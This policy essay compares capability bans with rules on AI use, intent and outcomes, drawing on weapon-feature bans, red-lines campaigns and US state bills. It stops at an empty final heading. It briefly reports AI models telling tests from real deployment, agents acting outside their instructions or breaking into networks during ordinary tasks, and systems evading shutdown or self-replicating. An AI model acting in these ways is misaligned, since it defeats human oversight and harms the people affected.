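# Restricting AI Capabilities or Regulating Use and Intent: What Bans on Weapon Features Show

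## What a rule on AI can target

Governments can try to prevent harm from artificial intelligence in broadly two ways: by limiting what an AI system is able to do, or by leaving the system unrestricted and punishing people who use it to cause harm. Legislatures have long faced the same choice over dangerous objects. They can ban a type of rifle or gas, and they can also punish killing regardless of the weapon. Few legal systems rely wholly on one approach, and the dispute is over which they should rely on more. That question is harder for AI than for most products because the most capable systems have many uses.

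The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, as opposed to software for one function. One such model may summarise a contract, write a computer program and plan a holiday. Models learn these skills from examples rather than having them programmed by hand. Developers show a network of simple processing units billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units (the model's weights) when the output is wrong. New skills sometimes emerge unpredictably, and researchers still poorly understand how the finished network works inside. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models.

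### Dual use, and where a rule can apply

General skills are "dual use", meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. A system that writes working code can also write malicious code. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and knowing about a vulnerability is as useful to an attacker as to an engineer trying to fix it. For this reason, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) rejects simple policies of refusing whole topics. It proposes judging each request on several dimensions of how the answer would help attackers and defenders.

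Removing a skill from a model entirely can also weaken its other abilities. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal to give cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers get, distinguishes controls on a model's general functionality from controls on its cyber skills alone. The general controls are more readily available, but they are crude and can make the model less useful overall. Controls on cyber skills alone do less collateral harm, but some of them still need research.

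A rule can apply at several points in a model's life, beginning with training, when developers create most of its skills. Training a frontier model takes so many specialised chips that there are few sites to watch. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the option of restraining AI, compares 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training with a single cluster of a few chips for running the same model. It also judges that verifying the deletion of every copy of a dangerous model would be prohibitively difficult. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that once a dangerous system exists, rules on training lose much of their relevance and governments have to regulate the running of the system instead.

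A rule can target a model's release, which follows training. A company may keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or it may publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and its safeguards are easier to remove. If the company keeps the weights, a rule can also target access, since the company can decide who gets which functions and can cut a customer off. After access is granted, the law can target only what the user does and the results.

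### Five kinds of rule

Suppose someone might use a model to break into a hospital's computer network and shut it down. Five kinds of rule could address this risk. The draft rules in the right-hand column are invented for comparison.

| Kind of rule | Definition | The hospital risk as a rule of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Capability restriction | Bans or limits what an AI system is able to do, whoever uses it and for whatever purpose | No developer may release a model that can break into a defended network without human help. |
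| Use rule | Bans or conditions a particular application of AI, whatever else the system can do | No one may run an AI system against a network without its owner's written permission. |
| Intent rule | Applies only if a person or company had a stated mental state | No one may use an AI system for the purpose of entering a network unlawfully. |
| Outcome rule | Attaches liability to a specified harmful result, whatever the design or intent | A developer whose AI system disables a hospital network must pay for the damage. |
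| Entity-based rule | Applies because of facts about a company, and not facts about one model or use | A company that spends more than a set sum on AI research each year must keep a plan against misuse and open it to inspectors. |

A capability restriction would deny the tool to a security tester whom the hospital has hired to attack its own network. She complies with the use rule, because she has permission, and with the intent rule. A student who points the same system at the hospital, honestly believing it is a practice site, breaks the use rule but not the intent rule. If either of them takes the network down, the developer is liable under the outcome rule. The entity-based rule applied to the developer before either of them used the system. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, favour an entity-based trigger.

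Statutes seldom use only one of the targets in the table. According to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its strictest duties for developers with at least $500 million in revenue. Those duties therefore depend on both the model's training computation and the company's revenue. These thresholds determine which developers the law covers, but they don't specify what those developers must do or limit what their models may be able to do.

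The European Union's new ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of real people without their consent, is even more mixed. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), the provisional text covered companies that market a system for the purpose of creating such content, companies that market one without reasonable safety measures against it, and deployers, meaning those who use a system. The part about safety measures comes close to a capability restriction. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul Weiss, advises makers of image, video and audio models to filter their training data and screen inputs and outputs. These steps all change what the product can do for a user.

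Under the EU's AI Omnibus, a provider is liable for non-consensual nude images only where such output is the system's intended purpose or a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The rule takes effect on 2 December 2026. It is narrower than the one Euronews (2026) described in May, which would make developers of large models directly responsible if people use their systems to create such images and sounds like a pure outcome rule.

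### The ladder of mental states

A rule based on intent has to specify what level of intent it requires. American lawyers usually take the levels from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes. The Code binds no court, but according to Justia's *The Mental State Requirement in Criminal Law Cases*, it has shaped the criminal law of most states. It has four levels of culpability, and a company that sells a model able to break into networks could fall under any of them.

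- Purpose: the result is the person's conscious object. The company sells the model so that its buyers will attack hospitals.
- Knowledge: the person is aware that the result is practically certain. The company wants only the money, but it has no real doubt that this buyer will attack a hospital.
- Recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act. The company's own tests showed the danger and it released the model anyway, without safeguards.
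- Negligence: the person should have been aware of such a risk and was not, and the failure is a gross deviation from reasonable care. The company never ran the tests.

Strict liability ranks below these and, according to Open Casebook, covers crimes for which the defendant's state of mind is irrelevant. The Code, which uses the term "absolute liability", allows it for minor violations, and for offences in other statutes only where the legislature's purpose to impose it is plain.

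Some of the Code's smaller provisions matter a good deal for AI. Proof of a higher level of culpability always satisfies a requirement for a lower one. If a statute doesn't specify a mental state, the prosecutor must show at least recklessness. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it unless he actually believes otherwise, so a developer cannot avoid a finding of knowledge simply by declining to confirm a strong suspicion.

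The Model Penal Code's three highest levels of culpability (purpose, knowledge and recklessness) require the prosecutor to prove something about what was in the defendant's mind. The fourth, negligence, compares the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person would have noticed and done, so a negligence rule works much like a safety standard. The term "intent rule" is therefore best kept for the first three levels, even though the Code uses "intentionally" to mean purpose alone.

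A rule on use can apply without any bad intent, though people often blur the two when they speak of regulating "misuse". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act bans sorting people by biometric data to infer their political opinions. A company that did this for harmless market research would still be breaking the rule. A use rule is therefore easier to enforce than an intent rule, since the enforcer need only show what happened. But it will sometimes catch people who meant no harm, unless the legislature writes in exceptions.

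### What lawmakers have chosen

Schwab and colleagues studied nineteen national jurisdictions and the European Union, none of which hosts a frontier developer. They counted a jurisdiction as hosting one if a company headquartered there had trained a model with at least 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026. Five researchers searched for statutes, bills, guidance and strategies, read the primary texts, and had outside experts check the findings for each jurisdiction. An AI model proposed the coding for about four-fifths of the 587 records, and a researcher checked every field against the source.

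Of the 127 prohibitions the search found, 90 target a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use prohibitions are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions. The paper doesn't give this share for outcome prohibitions. It also has no separate category for intent, so a criminal statute with a mental element has to be classified under one of the other three, and some of the 90 use prohibitions may apply only when there is intent.

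Capability prohibitions are also concentrated in a few places, with ten in the United Arab Emirates, six in Australia and three in India. None of the 127 prohibitions takes effect at a set capability threshold, and the drafting varies widely even on a single risk. For loss of control, in which a system escapes human correction, Emirati ethics principles impose a categorical ban, while New South Wales limits self-replication. India's guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions, and the EU's code of practice includes a commitment not to proceed.

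Only about half of the use prohibitions and two-fifths of the capability prohibitions name some way of detecting a breach. Absolute bans are the least likely to do so, with 27 of 39 naming none. Schwab and colleagues attribute this to absolute bans typically appearing in criminal statutes and ethics charters that depend on complaints, ordinary policing or reputation, whereas conditional bans mostly belong to regimes that already have a supervisor. These figures describe legal texts. The researchers did not observe whether anyone looks for breaches in practice, and police may still enforce a ban that names no detection mechanism.

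The count of 90 against 24 does not show which kind of rule works better. These governments cannot license or tax the companies that build frontier models, so they write rules for the people they can reach. Their prohibitions are most concentrated where they could be added to existing criminal or online safety law. The sample excludes everything military, as well as the United States and China, where developers build most of the leading models. The researchers chose the twenty jurisdictions for range and warn against generalising from them. They also counted one record per section of a legal text, which measures how much a government has written rather than how strict its rules are. Still, the count shows that these jurisdictions have little binding law on AI capabilities, so there is little experience to judge such law by.

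### Why compare AI with weapons

Bans on weapon features can supply some of the missing experience. A feature ban prohibits products with listed physical or technical characteristics, as the 1994 US assault weapons ban did for certain rifles. Laws and treaties of this kind go back decades. Researchers have tried to measure their effects, and manufacturers have had time and motive to design around them.

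An inspector can see a rifle's features, which stay the same until somebody alters the gun, but a model's skills are neither visible nor fixed. This important difference is where the comparison is weakest. Tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in real use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real deployment. Further training can add skills after the first round of tests, and so can more computing time. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that the same model reliably does better on many tasks when it has longer to work on them.

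If legislators struggled to define a weapon feature that anyone can see, they are unlikely to find it easier to define an AI skill that a test may miss. A feature ban that succeeded is a less certain guide, since its success may have depended on inspectors being able to see the feature. Rules on AI have one advantage, which is that a company running a model on its own servers can keep changing it, monitor how customers use it and withdraw it if necessary, whereas a gunmaker gives up control of a rifle when it sells it. The company loses that control if the model's weights leave its servers.

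## The case for restricting capabilities

People who want to restrict AI capabilities argue that punishment comes too late for the worst harms AI could cause, so governments should keep certain capabilities from reaching the public, or from existing at all. They would usually keep harmful uses such as fraud and sabotage illegal too. Their proposals range from mandatory testing to twenty-year prison sentences, but the reasons behind them are much the same.

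### Why punishment may not be enough

Criminal law and civil liability act after harm has occurred. They deter people who expect to lose more than they gain, and they make wrongdoers compensate victims. Neither would work for a pandemic engineered with an AI system's help, since courts can't compensate the dead and a company can't pay damages beyond what it owns. Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, warns of "serious and potentially irreversible damages to humanity" in his endorsement of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began in September 2025 and seeks international prohibitions. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who also signed, observes that people learned about the dangers of earlier technologies partly from their mistakes, and may not get that chance with AI.

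The threat of punishment also fails against people who don't fear or expect it, such as an attacker willing to die or a gang in a country that will not extradite. AI adds a problem of volume. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law regulates only use, the police have to respond to each fraud, while the model's developer may face no consequences and has little or no duty to prevent the next one. Ball thinks it is unjust to leave the whole burden to the police, and therefore to taxpayers.

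His example can be put in terms of deterrence, which depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose investigators can pursue 100 frauds a day. On a day with 200 frauds, each has a 50% chance of being investigated, but on a day with 10,000, the chance falls to 1%. The penalty would then have to be fifty times heavier to deter fraud as much as before.

Developers are also easier to supervise than users. Only a small number of firms build frontier systems, and Ball argues that the state can therefore see what they are doing without a large increase in its own capacity. Some precautions also fall mainly to developers, such as checking training data for security flaws and hardening a model against attempts to get around its safeguards. Use rules are not always less burdensome, because those that try to prevent harm in advance put the work on every business that deploys AI. Ball cites Colorado's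 2024 AI statute and the impact assessments in the EU's AI Act, and complains that such laws add paperwork without settling what a responsible deployment looks like.

Evaluators can also test a capability before release, when there is no use yet to inspect. And a system that acts on its own may do harm that no user intended. If an agent breaks into a network to finish an ordinary task, there may be nobody to punish under a rule based on intent.

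### From licences to red lines

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives an early and detailed version of this position. Its 24 contributors, not all of whom endorsed every claim, included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper focuses on four capabilities: helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. It argues that developers need regulating because such capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, because developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and because models can spread quickly to people who bypass the safeguards.

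Anderljung and colleagues proposed regulation rather than a ban. They wanted safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were building, and a means of enforcement, possibly licensing. Developers would assess each model for dangerous capabilities before release and let outside experts examine it. The results would determine whether the model was released freely, released with safeguards, or withheld.

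The 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledged that its definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a statute. The definition covered models that could have dangerous capabilities, because nobody could predict which ones would. The paper also judged that the models then in use did not yet appear to pose severe risks to public safety. That judgement is now out of date. By 2025, according to the organisers of the *Global Call*, Anthropic rated the risk of biological misuse from its newest models as medium, and OpenAI rated the risk from its own as high.

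The *Global Call* went beyond licensing and asked for prohibitions on things "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They want governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, do not endorse specific red lines and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats, but they offer two groups of examples.

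| Red lines on AI uses | Red lines on AI "behaviors" (what a system can do) |
|---|---|
| Handing nuclear launch decisions to AI | Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Deployment of systems that facilitate weapons of mass destruction |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Systems able to replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation |
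| AI that passes itself off as human | Systems that nobody can shut down at once if human control is lost |
| Child sexual abuse material and manipulation of minors | |
| Manipulation of large populations by systems more persuasive than human experts | |

The campaign is only partly about restricting capabilities. Its lines on self-replication and shutdown are the only ones that apply to development. A company could build a system able to help with weapons of mass destruction and keep it in the laboratory without crossing the line as drafted. The columns also overlap, since the example on mass manipulation requires both a superhuman skill and a harmful use of it.

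By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on such a list. The organisers have held six workshops in five countries and report that the same six domains came up at each: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. They had hoped that countries in the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative, might advance the idea. But according to the think tank Brookings, the leaders' texts from the June 2026 G7 summit did not mention that process.

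In the autumn, there was more support for the general idea of red lines than for any particular one. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, reported Volker Türk's appeal to the Human Rights Council. Later in September, 22 political leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. They asked for mandatory testing before deployment. They also asked for UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", so crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting but not automatically to a prohibition.

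Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies that committed themselves in November to common evaluation methods and incident reporting. The developers among them also promised mechanisms for shutting their models down. The declaration names no forbidden capability. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported CeSIA's complaint that the declaration was too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, a timetable that runs past the campaign's deadline, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

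The US government opposes global governance of AI. President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His science adviser warned the Security Council against a drift "toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The organisers of the *Global Call* reply that the Mine Ban Treaty became binding law even though the largest military powers did not join. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because a state that joins a mine treaty can give up its own mines, but a state that joins an AI treaty without the United States cannot supervise a developer in California.

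### Who wants a ban, and who wants less

The broadest prohibition comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, justifies the bill on the grounds that AI companies admit they don't fully understand their systems and that agents have recently acted outside their instructions. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, but the sponsors say none has taken meaningful steps to back this up. The bill would make the promise compulsory. Individuals could face up to twenty years in prison, which the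 sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, calls for the same prohibition by treaty in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026).

The companies' leaders ask for something more conditional. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have called for an international watchdog. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Security Council in September that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that all countries prohibit the use of AI to develop biological weapons, which, as worded, is a rule about use.

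Suppose a test shows that a new model can break into a hospital's network without human help. Under the leaders' call, the developer has met its duty by running the test and giving independent evaluators access. A licensing authority could refuse release or allow it with safeguards. The suggested red line on cyberattack would forbid an uncontrolled release regardless of the authority's view. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, building the model would be a crime if it counted as superintelligent or had one of the forbidden abilities. Ball would not ban the model, but proposes that private bodies authorised and overseen by the government certify developers who choose to join, and that those developers be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

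### Which reasons hold for everyday harms

The argument from irreversible harm justifies restricting capabilities only when the harm would be catastrophic. Every murder is irreversible, but legislatures don't ban kitchen knives for that reason. Punishment becomes inadequate when the harm is both irreversible and too large for any penalty or payment to match. Fraud is usually different, because a bank can refund a customer who loses money to it. Sexual images made without consent fall in between, because the victim cannot remove them once they circulate, but the harm falls on one person at a time.

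The police cannot find or deter every offender, whatever the scale of the crime, and Ball's example is an everyday harm, fraud, committed 10,000 times. But the example supports restricting capabilities less than it first appears to, partly because it doesn't specify whether the frauds come from thousands of people or from one. If one operator is behind them all, a single arrest ends them, and 10,000 victims leave much more evidence than one. Fraud is also not a separate skill that developers can remove from the model. An agent that cheats pensioners writes plausible messages, holds a conversation and fills in forms, and honest customers pay for the same abilities.

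But the developer can watch for suspicious patterns of use and close the account. Ball includes such monitoring among the safeguards he wants, and he still expects illegal conduct to be policed mainly after the fact. His example is a good argument against relying on use rules alone, but it gives little support to a capability ban.

Whatever the harm, supervising a few developers is easier than supervising everybody else, but only while few developers have the capability. Ball estimates that a capability which is expensive today will cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year, and so reach many more people. Supervising frontier developers therefore shows governments what is coming and gives them some time to prepare. This helps with a new and catastrophic capability but does little about scam emails, which older and cheaper models can already write.

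Tests before release are useful for both kinds of harm, but they can miss a dangerous skill, so not finding one is weaker evidence than finding one. A regulator can accept that uncertainty if mistakes would do little damage, by allowing release and correcting problems later. If mistakes could do serious damage, there is a case for regulating models that might be dangerous, even without proof that they are, as Anderljung and colleagues proposed.

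The point about autonomous systems counts against rules based on intent, but not against all law that applies after harm occurs, because a rule based on outcomes would still make the developer pay. Such a rule is enough when the developer can afford to pay for the damage. For larger harms, the case for prevention has to rest on the size of the harm, whether or not a person intended it.

### The objection that the skill does more good than harm

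Critics of capability restrictions object that the same skill usually does far more good than harm, so limiting it would prevent more good than harm. Anderljung and colleagues concede much of this for software, writing that discovering vulnerabilities could help defenders more than attackers, provided defenders find and patch flaws more effectively than attackers exploit them. Their paper also describes an experiment in which researchers asked a drug-discovery system for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. But chemists need toxicity predictions to keep medicines from poisoning people.

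A capability with a good record can still be worth restricting if the possible loss is large enough. For example, a hypothetical capability might save 1,000 lives a year but carry a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of helping to kill ten million people. In most years it would do only good, but the expected loss would be 10,000 lives a year, ten times the number saved. A restriction that removed all of the danger would be well worth the lost benefit. A restriction that gave up the same benefit but removed only a tenth of the danger would save 1,000 expected lives and lose 1,000, for no net gain. The lost benefits can therefore be reason enough not to restrict even a catastrophic capability if the restriction is only partly effective, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

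Supporters of restricting capabilities usually reply that only narrow, high-consequence capabilities need limits. The *Global Call*'s cyberattack example fits this, since it targets discovery and exploitation that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles" and would not forbid looking for flaws in software. Most security work would stay legal, but whether a model crossed the line would depend on how fast defenders patch, which is not a property of the model.

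The reply is stronger for biological and chemical weapons than for cyberattacks. Few people have a legitimate need for detailed help in that area, and most of them work at institutions a supplier could check. By contrast, anyone who maintains software has a legitimate reason to look for flaws in it.

Sanders and Casar cannot use this reply, because a system that surpasses human intelligence would be good at nearly everything. Banning it would prevent the medical research as well as the harm, so they have to argue that nobody could control such a system.

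## The case for regulating use and intent, and the proposal to regulate companies

People who want the law to target use and intent doubt that anyone can separate an AI system's harmful skills from its useful ones. They also think the blame for a crime belongs to the person who chose to commit it, not to the company whose software he used. Many of them would rather put public effort into protecting likely victims than into limiting models.

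### Skills that nobody can sort

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that whether a capability is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends messages that trick people into giving up their passwords. He may look through social media profiles, pick out employees who post a lot about themselves, write each of them a personal message, and then use the passwords he collects. Narayanan and Kapoor regard none of these tasks as inherently malicious. That is fair except for the last one, because logging in to somebody's account with a stolen password is itself a crime. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketer from a thief.

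Developers could give the model more information about its users so it could judge their intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would make people less safe, because a system with access to everyone's personal records is a new target for data theft. They expect controls inside the model to either block honest users or fail against determined attackers.

Leicht makes a similar point about teaching in *AI Is Not A Product*. A model that tutors children well has broad knowledge and explains things clearly, and both qualities would also help a dangerous criminal. He calls such capabilities "fairly inseparable".

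This argument is strongest for skills that nearly every user needs, such as writing and programming. It is weaker for biological weapons, where few people need detailed help. For these, Narayanan and Kapoor would focus defences on the materials, which an attacker still has to obtain with or without AI. They may be right that this defence works best, but that doesn't show that a developer couldn't withhold the knowledge as well.

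### Who should answer for the harm

Perault (2025) makes the legal case in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for a16z, a venture capital firm with a financial interest in light regulation of start-ups. A murderer is liable whatever the weapon, and lawmakers don't respond to a hammer attack by regulating how hammers are made. Fraud and civil rights violations are already illegal, and "there are no exceptions in the law for AI". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that attorneys general in states including New Jersey and California have recognised that they can use existing state laws against people who do harm with AI. Perault accepts that prosecutors may need technical training and that agencies may have to share more information.

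The hammer comparison leaves out products such as cars, medicines and explosives. Legislatures regulate how companies make these, even though killing someone with them is also a crime. Perault's argument shows that prosecutors will seldom lack an offence to charge when someone misuses AI, but it doesn't show that rules on the product are unnecessary.

Kapoor and Narayanan add an argument from liberty in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They think a government needs an especially good reason to act against harms nobody has yet demonstrated, to restrict people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or to bypass the normal democratic process. Limits on what AI companies may release restrict companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, and often address harms nobody has yet demonstrated.

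Their best example is a bill that Senator Feinstein introduced in 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing. The first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any description of bomb-making on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions. Under this intent rule, a chemistry teacher who published the same facts would have faced little legal risk. Kapoor and Narayanan also recall the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software, on which online banking now depends. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions. They acknowledge that the history is mixed, since terrorism with dynamite led to an expansion of federal surveillance that the country accepted.

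The White House took up the argument about responsibility in a framework for Congress in March 2026. The framework recommends that states not penalise developers when a third party uses their product unlawfully, according to PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*. It also says states "should not unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, compares the potential protection for developers to the statutory defences that US gun manufacturers have.

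A rule that places liability on the person who chose the harm is hard to apply when more than one person's choices contributed to it. Suppose a developer's own tests show that its model can break into hospital networks, the developer releases it without safeguards, and a customer then attacks a hospital. The customer is plainly guilty, but the developer also knew of the risk and took it. The framework would protect the developer if a court described the case as a customer's misuse, but might not if the court described it as a failure in the developer's design. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, calls this a grey area.

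Autonomous agents make it even harder to assign responsibility, because they may do harm that no user intended. Leicht expects some agents to act for many users at once, and others to have instructions so vague that they can't be said to represent anyone.

### The cost of limits, and the alternative

Supporters of use rules also expect limits on models to slow research. Daniel Castro, the president of the technology think tank ITIF, responded to the Sanders and Casar bill by calling a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake". He argued that more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, that many of the worst risks "remain speculative", and that China would continue to advance AI regardless. His first point applies to any broad limit on capabilities, but his point about China is mainly an objection to one country acting alone.

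Liability could also deter research. The AI LEAD Act, a proposed bill, would make developers strictly liable for "unreasonably dangerous" AI. Reason magazine quotes a critic of the bill, Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, who says AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, exists because researchers were free to release imperfect models and improve them. AlphaFold seems unlikely to have counted as unreasonably dangerous, but the risk of a lawsuit might still have deterred a cautious university.

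Large firms can bear such costs more easily than small ones because, as Perault points out, they can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a complicated statute. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard's warning that if the makers of general-purpose tools were liable for misuse, nobody could build them "except by big businesses with well funded legal teams". Narayanan and Kapoor also see a security problem in having so few developers. If thousands of applications rely on the same few models, one flaw exposes all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers would also have the deep access to models that safety work requires.

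Legislators can partly answer this objection by exempting small developers, as California's SB 53 does from its strictest duties. But if the law stopped large companies from publishing open-weight models, an exemption would not help the many small firms and universities that depend on those models.

Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Against phishing, they favour better email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff training. Against cyberattacks, they want schools, hospitals and power grid operators to use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems, and rewards for outside experts who report flaws. Against biological attacks, they propose screening orders for synthetic biology and tracking access to dangerous materials. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026)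 call resilience "the most neglected component" of the defence against AI risks and say it "must become central".

Kapoor and Narayanan favour it partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. In their May 2026 essay, they say open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting the closed ones would delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months at most. That delay would still help a hospital that is trying to repair its network, and they accept that restricting access might help in the short run. They have also become less confident about cyberattacks. In 2025 they wrote that advances in finding vulnerabilities tend to favour defenders, but in 2026 they warned that AI might upset the balance between attack and defence.

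Resilience is also difficult to achieve, because legislatures must provide money, agencies must work together, and thousands of institutions must act on what they learn. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government has a poor record at this, which is one reason a simple order to a few AI companies looks attractive. Resilience is not itself a rule on use or intent, and a government could pay for it and still restrict the most dangerous capabilities.

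### Where the supporters of use rules disagree

Some people who prefer to regulate use would still make exceptions for the most capable models. Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, thinks laws on frontier models should address only exceptional dangers, such as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. She would leave discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data to separate laws that apply to "how people use a system" rather than how developers build it. She wants a federal centre to define frontier models by the capabilities relevant to those exceptional dangers and to update the definition regularly. Kapoor and Narayanan are more sceptical of restrictions, but they support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems and consider testing before release a fairly mild measure if the government does it well.

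They also disagree about when the law should apply. Perault wants to enforce existing laws against people who cause harm. Howard wanted to regulate the use of AI in areas such as health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* similarly recommends basing a system's safeguards on its proposed use and its training data, because a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much harm as a large one. Rules of the kind Howard and Tech Policy Press propose require people to act before any harm occurs, and they can become very burdensome.

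### How a rule on hiring could reach a job advertisement

Ball and Ramakrishnan extend Ball's complaint that use rules create work for every business that deploys AI, when only five to ten American firms build frontier models. Their main example is Texas bill HB 1709, Capriglione's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Consumer protection measures in Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (HB 1709)*, the bill dates from December 2024, and a new version replaced it in March 2025 and became a much narrower law. Ball and Ramakrishnan count at least a dozen states where legislators proposed the same basic framework.

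HB 1709 aimed to prevent unlawful discrimination by AI systems. It defined a "consequential decision" as one with a material, legal or similarly significant effect on a consumer's access to certain services and opportunities, or on their cost or terms. The services and opportunities included jobs, housing, insurance, financial services and health care. An AI system was "high-risk" if it was a "substantial factor" in such a decision. A business that deployed a high-risk system had to write an impact assessment every year, and another within ninety days of a substantial modification. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, data, limitations and security, any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and what the business was doing about that risk.

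Ball and Ramakrishnan read "decision" as including the small choices that lead to a final one. They imagine a small business that advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement, which affects who has a chance to apply. The business would plausibly need an impact assessment and a risk management plan to post the advertisement. They think the same might be true if the business used a language model to help draft the job description.

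The bill's text supports this only in part. It exempted small businesses, as Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves mention when they introduce it, so the employer in the example would have to be larger. A "substantial factor" also had to meet all of these conditions:

- the person making the decision considered it;
- it was likely to alter the outcome;
- it weighed more heavily than any other factor.

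The wording of a job description would hardly outweigh everything else in deciding who gets the job. The advertisement is a better example. If a court treats who sees it as a separate decision, the platform's algorithm may well be the main factor in that decision. But the bill defined deploying a system as putting it into effect or commercialising it, which describes the platform better than the employer. The bill's definition of "consumer" also left out people acting in an employment context. Read literally, that might exclude job applicants, even though the bill listed employment among its consequential decisions.

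An employer would probably have won this argument in court but would have needed a lawyer to be confident of that, which supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's complaint. The bill's exemption for listed technologies, including calculators, spreadsheets and spell-checkers, would not have helped. It did not cover tools that were a substantial factor in a consequential decision, and only those tools were high-risk, so the exemption had no effect.

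Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such duties to deter some companies from using AI and, at others, to leave senior managers to decide whether to use it. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology when many people experiment with it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who want regulators to concentrate on use, also criticise laws that label a whole field such as hiring as high-risk. One employer may let software reject applicants while another uses it only to turn scanned forms into text, and these uses carry very different risks.

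### Punishing conduct instead

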